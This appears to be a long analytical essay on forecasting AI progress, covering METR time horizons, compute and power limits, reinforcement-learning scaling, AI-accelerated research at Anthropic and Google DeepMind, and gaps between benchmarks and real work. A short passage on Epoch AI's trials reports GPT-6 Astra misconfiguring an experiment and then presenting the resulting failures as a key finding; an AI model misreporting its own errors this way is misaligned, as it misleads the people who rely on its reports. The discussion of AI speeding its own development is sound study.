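With the same investment, the loss falls by 7% a year, the logarithmic index rises by a steady two doublings a year, and the horizon quadruples each year. The results in all three columns depend on the company continuing to multiply its compute. If it instead added only 192 units a year after year 4, the same amount it added in that year, the next doubling of compute would take 16 months instead of 6, and the one after that would take 32. Compute would still rise every year, but the horizon would grow in a straight line.

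Better algorithms work like extra compute, because they let a company reach the same performance with less calculation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Multiplied by a fourfold yearly increase in physical compute, this makes "effective compute" grow about elevenfold a year.

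### Chips, money and power

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in under five months. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown faster, by 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. It expects that growth to slow too.

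Time horizons therefore grew faster while growth in chip sales slowed. A developer can still increase its training compute faster than the world's supply grows, by buying a larger share of the chips or using a larger share of its own for training, but neither share can go above 100%.

Money sets another limit. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that four large American technology companies planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects the build-out to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, spending must grow 1.8-fold a year to keep compute growing 2.5-fold. That would take spending from $650 billion in 2026 to about $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $6.7 trillion in 2030, which is about a fifth of the present US economy. Revenues would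 have to match that spending, so the present rate of growth probably can't continue into the 2030s unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

Power may become scarce sooner than money. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computers. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year and a developer quadruples its compute each year, its demand for power nearly triples annually, and a one-gigawatt site would have to grow to eight gigawatts in two years. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined power, chip manufacturing, training data and delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was likely to be feasible by 2030, with power and chips the most likely obstacles. That would be enough to continue the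 fourfold annual trend until about the end of the decade.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modelled such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The core of their argument fits in a few lines. Let the horizon depend on algorithms, *A*, and compute, *C*:

h = k × (A × C)^p

Write *g* for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Then

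g_h = p × (g_A + g_C).

Whitfill and colleagues treat better algorithms as a product of investment in compute, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. If algorithms improve at *m* times the rate at which compute grows, the equation becomes

g_h = p × (1 + m) × g_C,

so the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth in compute. If compute went from quadrupling each year to doubling, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and a 7-month doubling time would become 14 months. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, the model delays month-long tasks at 80% reliability by seven years compared with simply extending the trend.

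The result depends on the assumption that algorithms never improve faster than compute allows, which rules out a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms on the same chips. Growth since 2024 fits poorly with that assumption, because the horizon has doubled about twice as fast as before without a matching rise in the growth of compute. The model may still describe what would happen if that extra source of progress ran out.

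### The rising cost of long tasks

A horizon can also grow because people let a model use more computing power on each task. Reasoning models can use it to think longer, try several approaches and check their work. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's main chart doesn't show what this extra computing power costs.

Ord divides the cost of a model's run by the time a person would need for the task, which gives a price per hour of human work. If cost and horizon double together, the hourly price stays the same. If cost grows as the horizon to the power *q*, the hourly price grows as the horizon to the power *q* − 1. With *q* = 1.5 and a horizon that grows tenfold a year, the hourly price would more than triple each year. Using METR's data on how performance rises with spending, Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly price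 was rising, and that some models working near the limit of their abilities cost about as much as the people they would replace.

That would mean part of the trend reflects how much people are willing to spend, which can't grow exponentially for long. But the evidence covers only a few models, and the price of a fixed level of performance falls quickly, so a task that is too expensive for a model today may be cheap for next year's. A chart of the longest task a model can complete for less than a human's wage would settle much of the question. If that length doubled as fast as METR's time horizon, rising costs wouldn't threaten the trend.

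### Reinforcement learning from a low base

The speed-up after 2024 coincided with a new use of compute, reinforcement learning. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, they then let the model attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. This second stage used very little compute at first, so companies could multiply it at little expense. The table starts with reinforcement learning at 1% of pretraining compute and multiplies it by ten at each step.

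| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| First tenfold increase | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| Third | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first two tenfold increases raise reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold while total compute only doubles. After that, another tenfold increase needs more than five times the total compute, so reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips. Progress would then return to roughly its old pace. At least one company seemed to have used up the first two increases by July 2025. xAI's launch presentation for its model Grok 4 showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining.

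*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. In charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, raising a mathematics score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute when the extra compute was used to answer questions, but about 10,000 times as much when it was used for reinforcement learning. Developers can make increases that large only if they start from very little reinforcement learning compute.

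This explanation fits the timing and Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved faster than other models. It was also the basis for the forecast that growth would return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months was close to its January estimates for models since 2024. The signs earlier in the year were mixed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below it at 80%. Todd inferred from Claude Mythos Preview's score on another index that its horizons were about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. The 80% figure would have meant six months of progress in two.

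The reinforcement-learning explanation is still possible for 2024 and 2025, because the forecast allowed until 2027 and a fit over a long period hides a recent change. If the boost did fade in 2026, something else has made up for it. Even a temporary boost would have had a lasting effect, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave the horizon about 11 times as long as two years of doubling every 7 months. Models would stay two years ahead of the old trend after the old pace returned.

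### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI's work on AI research is the obvious candidate for a replacement. METR tried to measure it from inside a leading company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

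METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence for the speedup is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased Anthropic models.

| What METR calculated | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
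|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The gap would also appear if only Anthropic had sped up. Another weakness is that the benchmarks in the index are close to saturation.

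The later, unreleased models continue the steeper line, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

A single jump, such as the one to Mythos Preview, can establish little. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that scores rose from about 153 points for Opus 4.6 to 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain is six months of progress. But a trend line that bends at Opus 4.6 becomes 4.28 times as steep, so the same two months count as eight and a half months of progress at the earlier rate.

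METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, and thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% refers only to the extra progress. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at 1.2 times that rate without AI. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times and the same share applies, the rate without AI would be about 1.1 times the old one.

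Outsiders can't check that share. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and could disclose that redactions had occurred. So the evidence that the rate doubled comes from a public index with known flaws, and readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement in attributing the doubling to AI.

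The finding also implies faster growth in the time horizon, because a doubled slope on a scale like the AECI corresponds to a halved doubling time for the horizon. That doubling time should then have fallen from about three and a half months in 2024 and 2025 to less than two months, but METR's November figure is 3.6 months. Both results can be right, since the November figure covers only public models, includes several developers and comes from new tasks. Still, nobody has yet seen Anthropic's pace double in METR's best-known measure.

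### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubled rate of progress implies a much larger change in the research itself. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, set out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for better algorithms. If training compute keeps its old growth rate, the multipliers must provide all the extra growth. Writing g_C and g_A for the two old growth rates, the multipliers' new rate has to be

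2 × (g_C + g_A) − g_C = g_C + 2g_A,

which is 2 + g_C/g_A times the old one. With equal old rates this is 3 times, and if algorithms had been improving twice as fast as compute it is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

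The required increase in labour depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If the multipliers must grow 2.5 times as fast, the required increase is about 6 times with that exponent, but under 4 times with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times with 0.3. The staff's estimate is weak confirmation, because people judge their own productivity poorly. Anthropic gives a similar warning about lines of code in *When AI builds itself*. Its engineers contributed 8 times as many a day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

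Whether such a speed-up sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 makes this precise. Let *A* be the level of algorithms, *R* the research effort and *g* the growth rate of *A*:

g = k × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When people do the research, research effort *R* grows as fast as companies can hire, and the growth rate *g* settles at a constant. When AI does the research, better algorithms also increase the research effort that the same chips can supply. If *R* is proportional to *A*, then *g* is proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.15 above β, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and growth is faster than exponential. If λ is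 0.15 below β, each doubling takes 11% more time, and growth gradually slows.

No public measurement is precise enough to tell these cases apart. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". As long as people direct the important steps, *R* can't rise in full proportion to *A*. Several forecasters nevertheless moved their dates earlier after the assessment.

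### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI had begun to automate some components while people stayed involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

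In an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people. He also credited it with the faster release schedule, which brought four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

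| | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Change in the growth of an index that includes unreleased models, plus redacted internal data | About twice the earlier rate, with AI the main cause |
| Google DeepMind's October report | Its own capability index and the whole research process | Steady growth and no significant speed-up |
| Kavukcuoglu in November | An executive's judgement of recent models | AI a major factor in quality and release pace |

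METR's and Google DeepMind's findings don't contradict each other, because they studied different companies with different indices. Anthropic may have automated more of its research. If the trend was steady at Google DeepMind and steeper at Anthropic, that would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer. METR is also an outside group, while Google DeepMind was judging itself on a question that has consequences under its own safety rules.

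Kavukcuoglu's statement is also compatible with a steady rate of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need a growing contribution from AI to keep its old pace, and more frequent releases need not mean faster growth in capability. His statement is harder to reconcile with the October explanation that compute and organisation caused Argon's above-trend score. The two statements are seven weeks and three models apart, so the company may have changed its view because of newer evidence, but it has not published an updated index that would show growth speeding up.

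## Comparing the trend with real work

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and few people on either side of the argument deny that models do worse on real assignments than on benchmarks. The two sides disagree about how much worse, and about whether the gap changes as models improve.

### A constant gap or a growing one

Suppose a model completes a real task that takes a person one hour about as often as it completes a 33-hour benchmark task. If that factor of 33 stays constant, the length of real tasks that models can complete grows at the same rate as the length of benchmark tasks, but reaches each level later. If the factor increases over time, the length of real tasks grows more slowly, and a forecast of real work that extends the benchmark trend gets worse every year.

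Write d_b for the doubling time of the benchmark horizon, d_w for the doubling time of the real-work horizon, and G for the ratio of the two horizons. As with the lag between two models, the delay in months is

L = d_b × log₂ G.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a lag of 18 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, or almost three years at a 7-month doubling time. The lag, L, stays constant if the doubling times for benchmarks (d_b) and real work (d_w) are equal. Otherwise, it changes by 1 − d_b/d_w months each month.

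The table starts from a real-work horizon of 12 minutes and a 33-fold gap. In both cases, the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but with the growing gap, the real-work horizon doubles every 7.2 months.

| Months from start | Constant gap: real-work horizon | Constant gap: delay | Growing gap: real-work horizon | Growing gap: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 min | 18 months | 12 min | 18 months |
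| 12 | 2 h | 18 months | 38 min | 24 months |
| 24 | 20 h | 18 months | 2 h | 30 months |

After two years, the real-work horizons differ tenfold even though the benchmark results are identical. A single comparison between a benchmark and a workplace gives G at only one date, so it can't distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires comparisons on at least two dates, with similar tasks each time.

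### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides two dates and estimates how often coding agents, without human intervention, finish the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for two task lengths.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
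|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so they advanced by more than one doubling in seven months. METR's success curve has two unknowns, so two bands are just enough to fit it. If the middle of each band (about 2 h 50 min and 5 h 40 min) represents the whole band, the curve gives the following horizons. The last column assumes that benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, which multiplies them by 3.8 in seven months.

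| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 h | 12 h | 3 months | shrinks by a sixth |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months | grows by half |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months | triples |

Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on how reliable the agents have to be. They improved most on long tasks that they still usually fail. In March, each doubling of a task's length halved the odds of success, while in October it cut them by only 37%. This flatter curve held down the 80% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time), an effect METR warned about in its own figures.

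The 80% row is also the least certain, because both its horizons are far below two hours, where these data begin. Rounding the percentages to whole numbers could alone put the March figure between 9 and 17 minutes and the October figure between 12 and 21 minutes. Rounding hardly changes the 50% row.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. On the October curve, a task would have to be nearly 40 times as long to lower the success rate that much. Some of the difference may come from the length of the tasks, but success rates clearly vary widely across research work, and a single average doesn't show this.

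OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the problem, but a four-hour task in October may be harder or vaguer than one in March. If so, the agents improved more than the figures suggest. They could also have improved less than the figures suggest, if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent.

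OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in September, in a report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the lengths are estimates as well. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes cut the success rate by more than half. Some of those interventions may only have supplied information that METR includes in its written instructions.

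The same distinction explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November report's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can evidently still be very valuable to someone who checks its work.

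### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. It draws on data from OpenAI and on figures that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison uses an 80% success rate throughout. Naam's ratios imply a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

| Benchmark or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time |
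|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon estimated from the ECI, same models | 33 | 41 | 18 to 19 months |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 | about 25 months |
| METR horizon estimated from the ECI, frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 | 25 to 27 months |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same models on both sides. The last row also includes the gap between those models and frontier models, so it exaggerates the difference between benchmarks and work.

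The 12 minutes for OpenAI is reasonable, at the lower end of the range that the two bands give for October. The benchmark side is less certain because Naam's horizons are converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared with 150 for GPT-5. At the launch rate of 5 points per doubling, from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, GPT-6 Astra should be 3.2 doublings ahead of GPT-5, which has an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

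But more recent models have needed fewer points for each doubling of the time horizon. The table shows how much the choice of conversion rate matters. The second and third rates come from 50% horizons, so using them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same pace.

| ECI points per doubling | Where the rate comes from | Estimated 80% horizon of GPT-6 Astra | Multiple of 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
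| 5 | Epoch AI, at launch | 3 h 50 min | 19 |
| 3.8 | GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | 7 h 30 min | 37 |
| 2.9 | GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | 20 h | about 100 |

Naam's 33-fold ratio is near the middle row and looks sensible, but defensible conversions give ratios from 19 to 100. The 26.7-hour estimate for the frontier on 1 September is harder to defend. It is six doublings above GPT-5. A model would need a score of 180 to reach it at the launch rate, and even at the steepest rate it would need about 167, roughly the highest score on the index in October.

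Comparing the two at 50% success avoids the conversion. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish METR tasks that would take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the 2 h 13 min that OpenAI's data imply for October, and real work is 15 months behind. This gap is smaller than Naam's but still large.

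Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. The two bands agree for March to October, but only at high success rates. Four months is little more than one doubling time, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide a doubling or look like one.

### Objections to Naam's comparison

Naam's critics say that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some of the assigned tasks may be impossible.

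The choice of index makes little difference. Epoch AI also publishes a version of the ECI for software engineering alone. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 164 on it, two points below its general score. Using the lower score shortens the estimated horizon by between a quarter and two fifths, depending on the conversion rate. At the launch rate, GPT-6 Astra's score would have to be 25 points lower, about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to remove a 33-fold gap. The conversion rate is more open to criticism than the index, because a different rate could almost halve the gap or triple it.

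Anthropic is harder to assess. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by only three points on the software index, or a 1.5- to 2-fold difference in horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold lead would put Anthropic 18 months ahead, and no public index shows a lead that large. Its unreleased models could be further ahead, but the 12-fold speed-up Cotra cites is the staff's guess about productivity and can't be converted into task length. Anthropic also redacted most of the internal evidence behind METR's assessment. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and wants it to publish data like OpenAI's, which would settle the matter.

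The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR checks its tasks before using them, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is actually a hardware fault, or to implement an idea that can't work. If a share *u* of the tasks is impossible, the success rate can't exceed 1 − *u*, however capable the agent is. With *u* above 20%, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

Suppose *u* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Among the possible tasks, the October success rates become 58% and 44%, and the 80% horizon rises from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. The March horizon rises from 13 minutes to 19 minutes. The real-work horizon then doubles every 6 months instead of every 19. The gap still widens, but much less, and it is almost three times smaller to begin with.

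Nobody has published the true value of *u*. One way to estimate it would be to give a sample of the tasks to researchers who did not write them, with the same instructions the agents get and no chance to ask questions. The researchers would fail some too, and their success rate would be a fairer standard for the agents than 100%.

### Witkin's critique of METR's tasks

Naam accepts METR's measurements and disputes what people infer from them. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the measurements themselves are close to worthless. The critique begins with five differences between benchmark tasks and real ones that METR had listed in its original paper:

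- A program can score every task automatically.
- No task involves working with or competing against others.
- Few tasks limit the resources the model may use.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them.

METR scored each task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors. On the messier half of these tasks, no model in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since METR itself regards those tasks as closer to real work.

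The 30% figure shows how much a clean benchmark overstates a model's ability. But it comes from models of early 2025, the best of which had time horizons of less than two hours, and it measures their level of performance rather than the rate of improvement. It would be evidence against the trend only if success on the messier half were also rising more slowly.

Witkin also criticizes the human baselines. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but one of these went only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most people still earned more by working slowly. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

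METR did not comment on Witkin's article, and many of these facts come from its own papers. Fox notes that one of the original paper's authors has answered critics of the method and maintains that the central findings hold. In its published answers to common questions, METR concedes much of the point about level. It says that models do worse on messier tasks, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's 33-fold gap is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is within that range.

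METR defends its results by pointing to the trend. It argued in the original paper that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, within a decade agents would still be doing many software tasks that take people days or weeks. An error of that size delays the trend by 23 months if the doubling time is 7 months, and by 12 months if it is 3.6 months. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which is the pattern a constant gap would produce.

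Witkin replies that the errors are not the same for every task. Experts may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one. If so, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and the true trend is shallower. This is a good objection. Suppose experts are no faster on one-minute tasks and ten times as fast on ten-hour tasks, roughly the advantage that METR's engineers had on their own code, and that the advantage grows smoothly in between. The expert's time is then the recorded time, in minutes, raised to the power 0.64, and every doubling time is 1/0.64 times as long. A 3.6-month doubling time becomes 5.6 months, and a 7-month one becomes 11.

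Even this large correction leaves the growth exponential. Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but leaving those tasks out barely changes most models' horizons. The critique is a strong reason not to read "12 hours" as twelve hours of an experienced employee's work, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the graph is uninformative.

### Work that needs judgement

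METR has since begun to test models on work that a program can't score. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation-design results nevertheless improved. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is real progress, but the grades only rank models. They aren't measured in hours or any other unit, so nobody can tell whether a year's improvement was faster or slower than the roughly tenfold growth in horizon that a 3.6-month doubling time implies.

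Epoch AI ran a test closer to an ordinary job, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees, where 100% means that it could safely hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

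*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had made it.

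In November Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on this work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. So the gap between benchmarks and work differs between models, even if the average gap were constant. This is also some evidence that data from OpenAI understate what Anthropic's models can do.

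Rising scores of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time and then matter suddenly. If a piece of work has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each with a probability of 65% will meet all ten about 1% of the time. That success rate rises to 14% when the probability for each requirement is 82%, to 60% at 95%, and to 90% at 99%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could improve steadily for years before an employer could stop checking its work. During that time, the gap between benchmark scores and finished work might seem to grow, then close quickly near the end.

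In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own work, and the models failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and removed the task from the trial. Removing it makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score will rise more slowly than the models improve.

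### Why checkable tasks may improve faster

In both trials, the models did worst where success is hard to define. Hong and colleagues found the models better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples or exercising judgement. The newsletter Understanding AI notes more generally that benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, while much human work is none of these.

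One reason to expect that difference to grow is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A developer can run and score a very large number of attempts when a computer can check the answer, but far fewer when scoring takes an expert an afternoon or depends on whether a research direction succeeds next year. Benchmark designers also need automatic scoring, so they tend to choose the same kinds of task that developers can train on. The benchmark trend would then measure progress on the part of the work where AI is improving fastest.

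In a July note on evidence about AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) wrote that AI research benchmarks often do not reflect work at the frontier. Agents might find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that specialists have already optimised heavily. METR added that most of these benchmarks have no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours, which makes it hard to measure the agents' progress against human performance.

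The evidence for a widening difference is still thin, and OpenAI's results by type of task only partly fit the argument. Agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved serving code, even though a computer can test whether the code runs and how fast it is. They succeeded at almost four fifths of the tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, which seems to need more judgement. Familiarity, access to internal systems or the consequences of a small mistake may matter as much as whether a computer can check the result. Skills can also carry over from tasks that developers train on to other tasks, and the better grades for evaluation design suggest that some do.

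To tell whether the gap is constant or growing, researchers would need to give successive models the same hard-to-check tasks and have people grade the results blind, alongside human work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

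## Judging a system at one point on the curve

In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser objected to two kinds of conclusion about AI. Some people see a model make mistakes when it writes a program and decide that AI will never do such work properly. Others talk to two successive models, notice little difference, and decide that progress has stopped. Schrittwieser compared both groups with the politicians and journalists of early 2020 who kept treating Covid-19 as a remote problem when case numbers already showed where it was heading. As evidence that AI was on a similar course, he cited METR's time horizons and an OpenAI benchmark that compares models with professionals in 44 occupations.

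A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, comes close to the reasoning Schrittwieser had in mind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.) The post points out that language models still make elementary errors in everyday use, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 can't have caused one in 2024. It also describes progress as slow, with moderate improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini.

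An elementary error is good evidence about the model that made it, but weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do, unless the same error persists across several generations of models while other errors disappear.

The point about moderate improvements is more serious because it compares models from different dates, but the argument depends on those dates. GPT-4 came out less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and o3-mini came out more than 22 months after GPT-4. If the two steps were equally large, progress slowed about sixfold, which would be a strong argument against exponential growth. But o3-mini was a small, cheap model, so it was a poor marker of the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out less than four weeks later with a horizon of an hour, compared with four minutes for GPT-4.

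### The comparison with Covid-19

Covid-19 shows how poorly a current level can predict a later one. Known infections in the United States went from a few dozen to 200,000 during March 2020, roughly twelve doublings. Anyone who judged the epidemic by its size on 1 March was wrong by a factor of several thousand by the end of the month.

But infections can be counted, whereas AI capability has no agreed unit. Even the case counts were imperfect. They rose partly because laboratories tested more people, much as changing the tasks METR uses can make its trend steeper.

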